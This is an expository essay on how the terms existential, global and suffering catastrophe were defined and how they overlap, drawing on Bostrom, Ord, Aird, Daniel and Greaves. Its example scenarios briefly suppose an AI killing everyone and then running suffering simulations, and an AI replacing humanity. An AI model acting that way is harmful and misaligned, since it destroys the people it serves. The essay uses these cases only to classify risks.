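# The names of existential, global and suffering catastrophes, and whether they need a common term

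## What the three terms were introduced to mean

Existential catastrophe, global catastrophe and suffering catastrophe are names for three kinds of very large disaster. Most people who use them study the long-term future, and many are in or around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Roughly, an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, a global catastrophe does serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, and a suffering catastrophe involves suffering on an astronomical scale. One event can belong to more than one category. People introduced the names separately between 2002 and 2020, without designing them as a set.

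### Risk and catastrophe

*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (MichaelA, 2020) distinguishes a risk, which is the chance of a bad event, from a catastrophe, which is the event itself. MichaelA is Michael Aird's user name on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Much of the literature uses the terms more loosely. In *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an earlier post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Aird complains that people use "existential risk" for both the chance of a catastrophe and the catastrophe itself, and hardly use "existential catastrophe" at all. His example comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed in a model of pandemics that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Beard and colleagues were unsure whether this meant that one such pandemic in ten thousand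 would wipe out humanity, or that one in ten thousand would carry a risk of doing so. The second reading is hard to believe, since any global pandemic carries at least a tiny risk of wiping out humanity.

This chance depends on what people know at the time. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) made this explicit in *Existential Risks*, which counted the first detonation of an atomic bomb as an existential risk because there was some concern that it would ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but in his usage there is a risk whenever the people deciding cannot rule the outcome out.

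### Existential risk

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in that 2002 paper, according to the *Existential risk* entry on LessWrong, another discussion site. He arrived at it by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the group's members would fare. They can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it, whereas a terminal harm annihilates or irreversibly cripples them.

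Bostrom's grid sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), which gives six boxes. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom put the thinning of the ozone layer in the global, endurable box. He marked the global, terminal box with an X and called the risks in it existential.

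Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that, if it came true, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". From the start, the term covered some catastrophes that humanity would survive. Bostrom similarly counted a life sentence in prison as a terminal outcome for a person, even though the prisoner is still alive. The loss of potential has to be permanent, so a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable in his sense, since humanity could eventually recover.

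Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition. An existential risk now threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". "Premature" and "desirable" are new. Extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Bostrom also set out four classes of existential risk:

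- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity;
- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity in a dismal form that it cannot put right;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them for good.

"Humanity" in this scheme means Earth-originating intelligent life. If *Homo sapiens* evolved or redesigned itself into something else, that need not be a catastrophe in any sense. Bostrom thought that permanently preventing such a change might be a catastrophe.

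Bostrom also changed his wording, and perhaps his mind, about whether an existential catastrophe has to be bad. In 2002 he wrote that if it were better not to exist, humanity's deliberate self-extinction should not count as an existential disaster. His 2013 definition counted every premature extinction, including any that some theory of value would rate as fairly benign. He expected most existential catastrophes to be bad, but he no longer made badness part of the definition.

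Much of Bostrom's case for caring about the category relies on expected value, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a one in a hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives. Bostrom supposed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lives about a century, that makes $10^{16}$ lives still to come. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point ($10^{-8}$) therefore has an expected value of a hundred million ($10^{8}$) lives.

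Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave the shorter definition that this report follows. *The precipice* (Ord 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and separately defines an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Ord used "potential" to mean the set of all futures still open to humanity, including whatever it could achieve by means not yet invented. He chose not to specify how that set determines the size of the potential, so people with different values can accept his definition and still disagree about which events fall under it.

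Ord sorted existential catastrophes by the kind of future in which humanity ends up stuck:

- Extinction leaves a world without humans. Aird, in his post on the Venn diagrams, limits the word to premature extinction. It leaves out cases where successors whom we would be glad to be replaced by take over, and cases where humanity dies out after fulfilling its potential.
- Unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation, and with no way back to it.
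- Unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation intact but in a terrible form, "with little or no value".

Failed continuation, in which humanity survives but loses its potential, consists of collapse and dystopia. Ord divided dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Dystopia*. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia. Some people want an enforced dystopia and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Most people want a desired dystopia, though it is permanently and deeply flawed. Ord's examples of desired dystopias include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, and one where people deliberately replace themselves with machines, not knowing that the machines cannot feel anything.

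Ord left vague how much potential must be lost, but said that in any existential catastrophe the greater part is gone and very little remains. A collapse still qualifies even if it leaves room for some very minor kinds of flourishing, or a remote chance of recovery. Aird would have added "the vast majority of" to the definition, because a reader could take "destruction" to mean total destruction. He classed smaller permanent losses as trajectory changes, which are persistent changes in the value of the long-term future. Existential catastrophes are extreme trajectory changes, and there can be many milder ones.

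Ord used the word "humanity", but Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he did not mean to exclude the value of other animals, the environment, the successors of *Homo sapiens* or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos.

### Global catastrophic risk

The second term, "global catastrophic risk", was defined more loosely. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) acknowledge at the start of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the term "lacks a sharp definition". They use it for risks with "the potential to inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", which could include volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear accidents, worldwide tyrannies and economic collapse. As a rough guide, they treat 10,000 deaths as too few and 10 million as enough, and they leave the cases in between undecided.

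The editors themselves worry that a category this wide may not be a single subject, and compare their book to an imaginary volume on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". They answer partly by pointing to causal links. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all disturb the climate by throwing soot and other particles into the atmosphere, and in many disasters much of the damage comes afterwards, as social order breaks down. They also give a practical reason, which is that people who study dangers one at a time may focus on whichever has caught the public's imagination, or miss that a precaution against one makes another worse.

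Bostrom and Cirkovic placed global catastrophic risks on an enlarged version of the 2002 grid, with a new row for trans-generational risks, which affect all future generations as well as the present one. On this grid, a global catastrophic risk is global or trans-generational in scope and endurable or terminal in intensity, and existential risks are an especially severe subset. In 2002 a global risk had to affect all of humankind, but by 2008 it only had to affect a large part of the human population.

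### S-risk and suffering catastrophe

In the 2008 diagram, Bostrom and Cirkovic noted that both scales could extend further. They wrote "Cosmic", with a question mark, past "trans-generational", and "Hellish" past "terminal", since on many theories of value some states are worse than death. They did not name the corner where the two meet.

Max Daniel explained s-risks, where the "s" stands for suffering, in a 2017 talk for the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), which works on preventing extreme suffering. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, defined the term as a risk whose adverse outcome would bring about "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The wording at the top of the published talk has since changed. He compared the severity to that of factory farming but made the scope far larger.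 As an illustration, he retold a television story in which a man breaks the will of a digital copy of a human mind by making her live through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. The outcome Daniel had in mind would be something like this repeated across an enormous population of such minds, rather than the single case in the story.

Daniel presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risk in both the talk and its subtitle. According to a note added in 2019, however, this classification depends on how one understands humanity's potential.

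For some years the event had no settled name, and some writers used "s-risk" for both the suffering and the chance of it. Aird wanted separate words for the two, so in a footnote to his July 2020 post he proposed "suffering catastrophe", a phrase he had not seen anywhere. An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, and a global catastrophic risk is the risk of a global catastrophe, so he reasoned that an s-risk could be the risk of a suffering catastrophe.

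### Arepo's two comments

Aird's post showed the three categories as overlapping circles. More than two years later, on 12 September 2022, a forum user called Arepo questioned the terms themselves in two comments on the post.

Arepo wondered whether to reject all the existing terms and start again, because organisations use them inconsistently with each other and the words are a poor guide to their meanings. An existential catastrophe need not threaten anyone's existence, or even seem catastrophic. A global catastrophe may affect only part of the globe, or extend beyond it.

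In the other comment, Arepo said it would be useful to have a term for the union of any two of the three circles, especially global and existential catastrophe. A union is everything that belongs to at least one of the categories, so this one would include the Spanish flu, which was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, and human extinction, which would be both. A word or phrase for such a set is a union term. Arepo suspected that one union term might not be enough, given how much ambiguity and uncertainty there was to account for.

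## Which catastrophes belong to more than one category

Aird drew three Venn diagrams in 2020 because people were using some of these terms as synonyms, or treating one category as a subset of another. The first diagram divides existential catastrophe into extinction and failed continuation, the second adds global catastrophe, and the third adds suffering catastrophe. He placed example scenarios in the diagrams and warned that the size of a region does not show how likely its scenarios are.

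Any event is either in or out of each of the three categories, which makes $2^3 = 8$ combinations. One combination is for events in none of the categories, such as the theft of a car. The other seven are the regions of the full diagram:

| Categories | Scenario | Why it stays out of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Existential only | Humanity peacefully locks in a single fundamentalist religion for good | Nobody dies of it, and most people are content |
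| Global only | The Spanish flu | Tens of millions died, but humanity recovered |
| Suffering only | A universe ends up one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness | The happiness outweighs the suffering, and no disaster strikes humans |
| Existential and global | An engineered pandemic kills everyone | No vast new suffering follows |
| Existential and suffering | People decide to lock in vast nonhuman suffering | Human deaths and economic losses do not rise |
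| Global and suffering | A war kills tens of millions, and the victors run vast numbers of suffering digital minds until a later government stops them | Humanity still achieves most of what it could have |
| All three | An AI kills everyone, then runs huge numbers of simulations containing beings that suffer | It meets all three definitions |

These classifications assume Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, Bostrom and Cirkovic's loose definition of a global one, and a moral view on which enough happiness can outweigh suffering. Changing any of these assumptions changes which categories some scenarios belong to.

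### Extinction and dystopia

Human extinction would also be a global catastrophe. As a rough guide, Bostrom and Cirkovic count an event as a global catastrophe if it causes either 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, and the death of everyone on Earth would far exceed both thresholds.

A slow extinction is harder to classify. Suppose that people everywhere chose to stop having children, and the last of them died of old age a century later. The essay *Not all extinctions are equal* compares extinction scenarios by factors that include suffering and consent. This one would involve little suffering, people would have consented to it, and deaths would not spike in any year. It would still be a global catastrophe, but only under the economic half of the guide, because a shrinking workforce would cause 10 trillion dollars in losses long before the end.

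Only some failed continuations would also be global catastrophes. Aird expected an unrecoverable collapse to be one, since it would probably kill a great many people and involves major economic damage almost by definition. A desired dystopia might not be one, because most people would favour it and nobody would have to fight or die to bring it about. Perhaps nobody who lived through it would ever see it as a catastrophe. Aird thought that some totalitarian regimes could also take over with little bloodshed. Another possible exception he gave is what Bostrom called plateauing, in which progress levels off for good, perhaps a little above where it is today.

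In his earlier post for Convergence Analysis, Aird contrasted slow existential catastrophes with ones that fit the everyday meaning of "catastrophe", such as a nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter. The latter happen over a fairly short time, have a fairly clear beginning and end, and cause destruction that people notice as it happens.

A civilisation that stagnates may never develop a technology that would have saved lives or made people richer. Aird would not call a catastrophe global because of such late, indirect losses alone, though he thought the point debatable and relatively unimportant. It matters a good deal for the diagram, because if missed gains count as losses, almost any permanent dystopia will eventually cost 10 trillion dollars, and very few catastrophes will be existential but not global. Bostrom and Cirkovic's guide sets no time limit, so Aird's restriction to rapid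 and direct damage, though sensible, is an addition to their definition.

### Where suffering overlaps with the rest

Most catastrophes that are both existential and suffering catastrophes are dystopias. In one of Aird's examples, a stable global dictatorship keeps billions of people in each generation in slavery-like conditions. In another, the members of a society like living in it, but they spread wild animals to other planets or create huge numbers of digital minds without recognizing that the suffering of these beings is a problem. This could happen without any rise in human deaths, because the beings that suffer are not human.

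A forum user called Rocket asked why Aird had classed the decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering as failed continuation. Aird replied that destroying humanity's potential essentially means ruling out any future close to the best possible one. He conceded that "vast" and "suffering" are vague, and that even the best possible future might contain what someone could call vast suffering. He had meant an astronomical amount of suffering among beings whose welfare matters morally, and he thought a future with that much was quite likely not close to the best.

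Aird's test is easier to meet than Ord's. Ord said that very little potential remains after an existential catastrophe. A future half as good as the best possible one meets Aird's test because it isn't close to the best, but it doesn't meet Ord's because it still has plenty of value. Locking in nonhuman suffering might therefore be existential by Aird's test and not by Ord's, depending on how good the rest of the future is.

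Extinction can also be a suffering catastrophe, most obviously if an AI causes it and then creates beings that suffer. In a footnote, Aird mentioned the more speculative possibility that human extinction might count as a suffering catastrophe if vast numbers of beings are suffering elsewhere in the universe and humanity could one day have helped them. This stretches the term a long way, because a pandemic that killed everyone would then belong to all three categories even though it caused none of the suffering elsewhere.

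### Global and suffering, but not existential

The hardest region to fill is the one for scenarios that do serious damage to people worldwide and involve suffering on an astronomical scale, yet leave most of humanity's potential intact. No historical event qualifies, because Daniel's 2017 definition requires far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. Aird's dictatorship does not fit either. It reaches an astronomical scale by lasting for many generations, and the longer a dystopia lasts, the closer it comes to being permanent and therefore existential.

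Two kinds of scenario do fit. In one, the suffering ends. Suppose a world war kills tens of millions of people, and the winners then use digital minds as workers, in numbers far beyond any population Earth has held. They treat these workers as cruelly as the man in Daniel's television story treats his captive. Two centuries later a new government shuts the system down, and humanity goes on to a long and good future. In the other, the suffering never ends but remains a small part of a very good future. For example, the losers of the war might found a distant colony that keeps its suffering workers for ever, while everyone else flourishes.

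Both scenarios can be disputed. Someone could split the temporary one into two events, a global catastrophe followed by a suffering catastrophe. Aird's wording allows treating them as one, because he says a suffering catastrophe overlaps with a global one if "the events that cause them" involve major human fatalities. The permanent colony scenario depends on a moral view in which the flourishing outweighs the suffering.

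Only a narrow range of suffering catastrophes would leave humanity's long-term prospects intact and so not also be existential catastrophes. Digital minds make such a case much more plausible, because they could experience an astronomical amount of suffering in a short time. With biological beings alone, the same amount would take many more generations or planets, and humanity would be less likely to emerge with its prospects intact.

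### How the regions move with one's values

The table's example of a suffering catastrophe that is neither existential nor global comes from a passage that the Center on Long-Term Risk updated in 2019 on the page for Daniel's talk. In this example, suffering fills one quarter of the universe and happiness fills the other three quarters. The suffering is astronomical, but whether the outcome is also existential depends on whether such a universe could be humanity's full potential. Anyone who thinks it could be seems to have to believe that vast happiness, or something else desirable, outweighs the suffering.

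Some arithmetic makes the disagreement more exact. Let a universe full of happiness be worth 1, suppose that the suffering is as intense as the happiness, and let $w$ be how heavily one weighs suffering against an equal amount of happiness. The mixed universe is then worth

$$V = \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}w.$$

Someone who weighs the two equally ($w = 1$) values it at one half. At $w = 3$ it is worth nothing, and at any higher weight it is worse than an empty universe.

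Even people who agree on $w$ can disagree about whether the outcome is existential, because a loss of potential depends on what else was possible. If $w = 1$, no universe of that size could avoid the suffering, and the mixed one was the best available, then humanity has lost no potential and the outcome is only a suffering catastrophe. If $w = 1$ but an entirely happy universe was possible and somebody prevented it, half the potential is gone. The outcome is then existential by Aird's test, because it is not close to the best possible, but probably not by Ord's, because half the value remains.

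The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) has a more lopsided example, in which an event creates $10^{25}$ unhappy beings in a future that already contains $10^{35}$ happy ones. If each unhappy being subtracts as much value as a happy one adds, the event reduces the future's value by one ten-billionth. Suffering would have to count ten billion times as much to cancel out all the happiness. The article calls this an s-risk but not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would have been better still if the unhappy beings had been happy too.

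The example also depends on how much suffering one already expects, because the article defines s-risks by suffering that is significant "relative to expected future suffering". Someone who already expects $10^{30}$ unhappy beings might not call $10^{25}$ more significant, since that is an increase of one part in a hundred thousand.

Aird pointed out that on a sufficiently suffering-focused theory of ethics, anything short of almost eliminating suffering might count as an existential catastrophe. He warned that his last diagram might be inaccurate for people who hold such a theory. All suffering catastrophes would then be existential. The diagram would lose two regions, one for catastrophes that are only suffering catastrophes and one for those that are global and suffering but not existential, leaving five. Many futures that most people would consider very good would also count as existential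 catastrophes.

If the overriding aim is that nobody suffers, the painless extinction of all sentient life might involve no loss that matters, so it might not count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. Bostrom's 2013 definition would still include it.

### How the regions move with definitions

Values mostly affect the boundary of the existential category, while the boundary of the global category depends more on which definition one uses. Jaime Yassif, who worked on biological threats for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined a global catastrophic risk as anything that might permanently change the course of civilisation and so damage its long-term prospects or, at worst, endanger its survival. Aird noted that, taken literally, this definition could include events that cause no immediate deaths or economic damage and that nobody at the time recognises as catastrophes.

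Every existential catastrophe could then also be a global one. The peaceful lock-in of a single religion would become both existential and global, and the lock-in of nonhuman suffering would belong to all three categories. No catastrophe would be only existential, or existential and suffering but not global.

Yassif's definition also excludes events that Bostrom and Cirkovic's includes. The Spanish flu did enormous damage, but it is hard to show that it permanently lowered humanity's prospects, and if it did not, it was not a global catastrophe in Yassif's sense. Under this definition, a catastrophe is global but not existential if it does lasting damage but leaves most of humanity's potential in place, so the two terms describe much the same idea at different levels of severity. Usage elsewhere is just as unsettled. According to the paper *The existential risk space of climate change*, existential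 risks can be seen either as a subset of global catastrophic risks or as a synonym for them.

For someone who accepts both Yassif's definition and a strongly suffering-focused ethics, every suffering catastrophe is also existential and every existential catastrophe is also global, so only three of the seven regions remain.

The definition of an existential catastrophe can also vary, and Greaves surveys the more formal options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. In a comment on a forum page for the paper, a reader argued that human extinction would not be an existential catastrophe if another intelligent, sentient species would probably evolve afterwards. On that view, a pandemic that killed everyone might be only a global catastrophe.

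Arepo raised a similar problem about collapse a few days before the two comments on terminology. After a collapse, humanity might be unable to recover, for example because it had made much of the planet permanently uninhabitable, or it might be able to recover but never do so. Arepo thought inability to recover was much more specific, and so much less probable. If only that kind of collapse is existential, many collapses from which humanity never recovers count only as global catastrophes, which is odd because the existential category is meant to cover the loss of humanity's future.

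### Whether every s-risk is an existential risk

Daniel called s-risks "the worst existential risks" in the title of his 2017 talk. He compared them with extinction on Bostrom's two scales, scope and severity. Extinction affects all future human generations and removes everything valuable. Daniel argued that an s-risk is worse on both scales because it threatens sentient life throughout the universe and brings about things that are bad in themselves as well as removing good ones. If extinction is bad enough to be existential, it seems that anything worse on both scales must be existential too.

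The weak point is the severity scale. Daniel described it as measuring how bad an outcome is for one affected individual, but whether humanity has lost its potential depends on how the future goes for everyone as a whole. In a mostly happy universe, the victims may be worse off than if they had never existed, while the universe as a whole is close to the best one possible. This holds even for a cosmic number of victims if happy beings far outnumber them.

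In an article on astronomical suffering, first published in 2016 and last edited in 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk objects that Bostrom's definition groups vast suffering with extinction. It urges people to distinguish existential risks from suffering risks, partly for the practical reason that people often used "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction, and so left out how good or bad the future would be if humanity survived.

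Aird called it a mistake to treat s-risks either as entirely distinct from existential risks or as a subset of them. His dystopias show that the two categories overlap, and he quoted the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering to show that some s-risks are not existential risks.

The case that s-risks and existential risks overlap is very strong. One shared example is enough, and almost any moral view will class some dystopia with astronomical suffering as a loss of humanity's potential. The case against making s-risks a subset of existential risks persuades only people who think that something good can outweigh suffering on that scale. Daniel's institute was committed to suffering-focused views, and on the strictest of these his title is correct to treat s-risks as a subset. But as a classification for people who disagree about ethics, it assumes an answer to one of the questions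 they disagree about.

### Whether overlap counts as a relation

Partial overlap is a definite logical relation, so Arepo was wrong, in a later post, to take Aird's partly overlapping diagrams as a sign that the terms have no formal relation to one another. For existential and global catastrophes, partial overlap means that some catastrophes are both, some are existential but not global, and some are global but not existential. Any of these three claims could turn out to be false. The second is false on Yassif's definition, under which every existential catastrophe is also global.

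Arepo's complaint is much stronger as a point about how useful the terms are. When one category lies inside another, people can reason from the smaller to the larger. Anyone who knows that an event is an extinction can infer that it is a global catastrophe, and that extinction is no more likely than global catastrophe. Neither inference works when categories only partly overlap. Someone who knows that an event is existential can't infer whether it will kill many people or cause astronomical suffering, and nobody can find the chance of at least one kind of catastrophe by adding up the chances of each.

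The distinction also matters when people choose what to work on, because a project can reduce one kind of risk without reducing another. Daniel observed that building disaster shelters may make extinction less likely but, to a first approximation, does not change how the future goes if humans survive. The Center on Long-Term Risk suspected that shelters might even make the future worse on average, if the survivors rebuilt with worse values and more dangerous arms races. In Daniel's toy example of the opposite case, a superintelligent AI shuts itself down after a thousand years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would prevent a long-lasting s-risk. A donor who is told that a project reduces existential risk therefore still needs to know which scenarios it makes less likely.

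## The name "existential catastrophe"

Seven weeks after the two comments on Aird's diagrams, Arepo (2022) developed the complaint about this name in a full post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk.) Arepo argues that an existential catastrophe "doesn't necessarily relate to existence", since a civilisation that lasted until the end of the universe could still have suffered one if it had much less welfare than it might have had. Arepo's second objection is that an existential catastrophe could happen without anyone alive recognising it, for example if a civilisation lived happily on Earth until the sun died, and perhaps survived even that, but never spread across the universe.

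### Whether existence has to be at stake

Arepo had two reasons for excluding the low-welfare civilisation from the category. The first was that nobody can say exactly how much welfare a civilisation must lose to qualify. The second was that people should ask how good future lives will be separately from how many there will be. The threshold is vague, but any category that includes partial losses will have this problem, so the second reason is better.

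But a later part of the same post weakens the charge. Ord had written that dystopias must eventually end, and that humanity would then be more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to recover. Arepo inferred that collapses and dystopias do most of their harm by keeping humanity on Earth, where it dies out much sooner than if it had settled other planets. They could therefore count as premature extinctions. If so, "existential" suits most failed continuations quite well, because they cut humanity's existence short. It doesn't suit a totalitarian government that rules the universe until the universe runs down, but Arepo doubted that Ord considered this plausible.

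In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) began with the simplest definition available, that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They liked its clarity but thought it missed something. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. The eruption ends humanity's existence, but the worst of the damage came with the takeover, after which extinction was only a matter of time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore wanted to call the takeover the existential catastrophe, even though humanity's existence ends thousands of years later.

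In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (*The Monist*, 2024), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argued more fully that extinction is too narrow a definition. She started with the extinction of the human species and revised the definition in stages. Like Bostrom, she counted only premature extinction and excluded cases in which humanity evolves into something else. She also excluded replacement by an unrelated species with the same intelligence and sentience, and a move to other planets. She arrived at the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Even this might count too much as a catastrophe, because, as she acknowledged in a footnote, an AI without feelings could replace humanity and then create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

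The repaired definition still leaves out cases that Greaves thought similarly bad. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. The climate case is the best evidence for Arepo's charge, because a large number of possible future people would never exist even if humanity lasted exactly as long as it would have otherwise.

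### How much has to be lost

Greaves therefore looked for a definition that would cover any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. One option is to count any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether an event qualifies. A takeover that looks permanent might collapse after ten years, in which case it would not have been an existential catastrophe.

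Trivial acts can qualify too. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across the road. This slightly changes who meets whom and which people are born, and a century later one of those people founds a permanent dictatorship. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* calls this result "arguably a little strange", though Greaves saw no practical harm in it. Nobody could have predicted the dictatorship, and not helping the stranger was just as likely to lead to one.

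The alternative is to use expected value, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already done when they defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They had in mind a totalitarian regime that leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, so it is unclear whether it covers this regime. If it does, and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent after all. If it doesn't, the category leaves out the kind of event that people should try to prevent. Under a definition based on expected value, the regime's takeover counts as an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens.

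If the chance of escape later disappears, that counts as another existential catastrophe. The takeover might cut expected value from 100 to 10, and the loss of the last escape route might cut it from 10 to 1. Humanity would then still exist after two existential catastrophes, which is hard to reconcile with the everyday meaning of the word.

Greaves made the condition exact. In plain notation, an event $C$ qualifies if

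$$EV - EV(C) > \alpha \times \big(EV - EV(\text{extinction})\big).$$

Here $EV$ is the expected value of the future as things stand, $EV(C)$ is its expected value if $C$ happens, and $EV(\text{extinction})$ is its expected value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. The number $\alpha$ is a large fraction, for which Greaves suggested 90%, though she thought 50% would also be reasonable. She saw no harm in leaving $\alpha$ vague, since the concept is vague in the same way.

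Suppose that $EV = 100$, $EV(\text{extinction}) = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. An event then counts as an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than 50 units of value, so one that leaves 40 qualifies. With $\alpha = 0.9$ it would not, because an event would have to leave less than 10. Ord's remark that "very little remains" after an existential catastrophe suggests a value of $\alpha$ closer to 0.9. A future of widespread torture, worth −50, would qualify with either value of $\alpha$, because it is worse than extinction.

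The test works only if extinction is very bad. If extinction would make no difference to the value of the future, the threshold on the right-hand side is zero, and any loss, however small, qualifies as an existential catastrophe. If extinction would be an improvement, the results are absurd. For example, if $EV = 100$, $EV(\text{extinction}) = 120$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is −10. An event that raises the value of the future from 100 to 105 then qualifies, because its "loss" of −5 is greater than −10, but extinction does not, because its "loss" is −20.

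Some people do hold views like this, perhaps because they give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or believe that humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves. Greaves pointed out that even they would probably want a word that covers, say, a permanent totalitarian takeover, but they would need to measure it against something other than extinction. For people concerned about the harm to animals, she suggested using only the value of the human lives that extinction would prevent as the comparison.

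### Catastrophes and the discovery of catastrophes

The formula also needs a rule for working out $EV(C)$, and Greaves used a case called "secret lock-in" to choose one. In this case, a dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to see the regime fall in their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the regime's inner core knows this. Everyone else later finds out. Intuitively, the existential catastrophe happened when the regime took over, not when they found out.

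An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the regime falls, 10 if it is permanent, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. Before the discovery, people reasonably think there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent, so expected value is $0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 10 = 82$. Then they find compelling evidence that raises this chance to 95%, and expected value drops to 14.5. The loss of 67.5 is well over half of 82, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

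This happens because the calculation treats the discovery as evidence about the world, which is called conditioning. Greaves preferred counterfactual imaging, which is based on what the discovery would cause. Finding evidence doesn't make the regime any more permanent, so under imaging the chance of permanence stays at 20% and the expected value stays at 82. The takeover still qualifies if one describes it as a takeover by a permanent regime, since that would reduce the value of the future to 10 whether or not anyone knew.

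People had noticed the problem years earlier. On the discussion page announcing Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a commenter complained that learning of a comet on its way to Earth would count as a catastrophe in its own right. Another joked that one should then avoid looking into existential risks. One of the report's authors replied that they had specified objective probabilities for this reason. Spotting a comet on a collision course doesn't change the objective probability that it will hit the Earth.

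Greaves took that option seriously because people do speak of chances in this way. When President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", he seems to have been describing the situation as well as his own state of mind. But the chance of an event can depend on whether one describes the world in terms of chemistry, psychology or politics, and it is unclear which description should determine what counts as an existential catastrophe. She slightly preferred probabilities based on the available evidence.

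### What potential adds

Bostrom and Ord wrote about humanity's potential rather than expected value. Greaves tested three ways to understand "potential", using the example of a dictatorship that humanity has about a 1% chance of overthrowing. Suppose that the future is worth 100 if people overthrow the dictatorship and nothing if they don't.

If potential means the value of the best future still possible, it remains at 100 and no existential catastrophe has occurred, which seems wrong. Greaves added that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity even after extinction. If potential means how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course, the definition leaves out the main danger, because in many of the scenarios that worry people, humanity follows nothing like that course.

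That leaves expected value, which falls to 1. Greaves concluded that "potential", properly understood, means expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say so. Ord deliberately left the measure of potential open, so his definition allows this reading but does not require it.

A purely descriptive definition, one that doesn't mention value, would avoid some arguments about ethics. Ord and Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that this might have advantages, and one reason she considered is that some scientists are discouraged from using openly evaluative language. *Democratising Risk* goes further and recommends separating the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of human existence. Greaves was unconvinced that the definition needed changing. Researchers can use an evaluative concept to pick out events that matter, such as the lock-in of a dictatorship, and then study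 those events in neutral terms.

Greaves did accept one more descriptive restriction, that the loss must be permanent. In one hypothetical case, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live under torture. The sadist then dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If the victims outnumber everyone who would live after 2200, the loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction. Because the loss isn't permanent, this would be a suffering catastrophe but not an existential one. Her preferred definition thus covers only events that permanently destroy a large fraction of the future's expected value.

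### Whether it has to look like a catastrophe

Under that definition, Arepo's happy civilisation might have suffered an existential catastrophe, depending on how one values additional lives. On the totalist view, the value of the future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Bostrom's figures for a billion more years on Earth gave $10^{16}$ lives, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of a very large future contained $10^{35}$ happy beings. If humanity had only a one in a million chance of a future that large, the expected number of happy beings would be about $10^{29}$. An event that confined humanity to Earth would leave $10^{16}$ happy lives, roughly one part in ten trillion of that number. The event would count as an existential catastrophe at any value of $\alpha$ that anyone has proposed.

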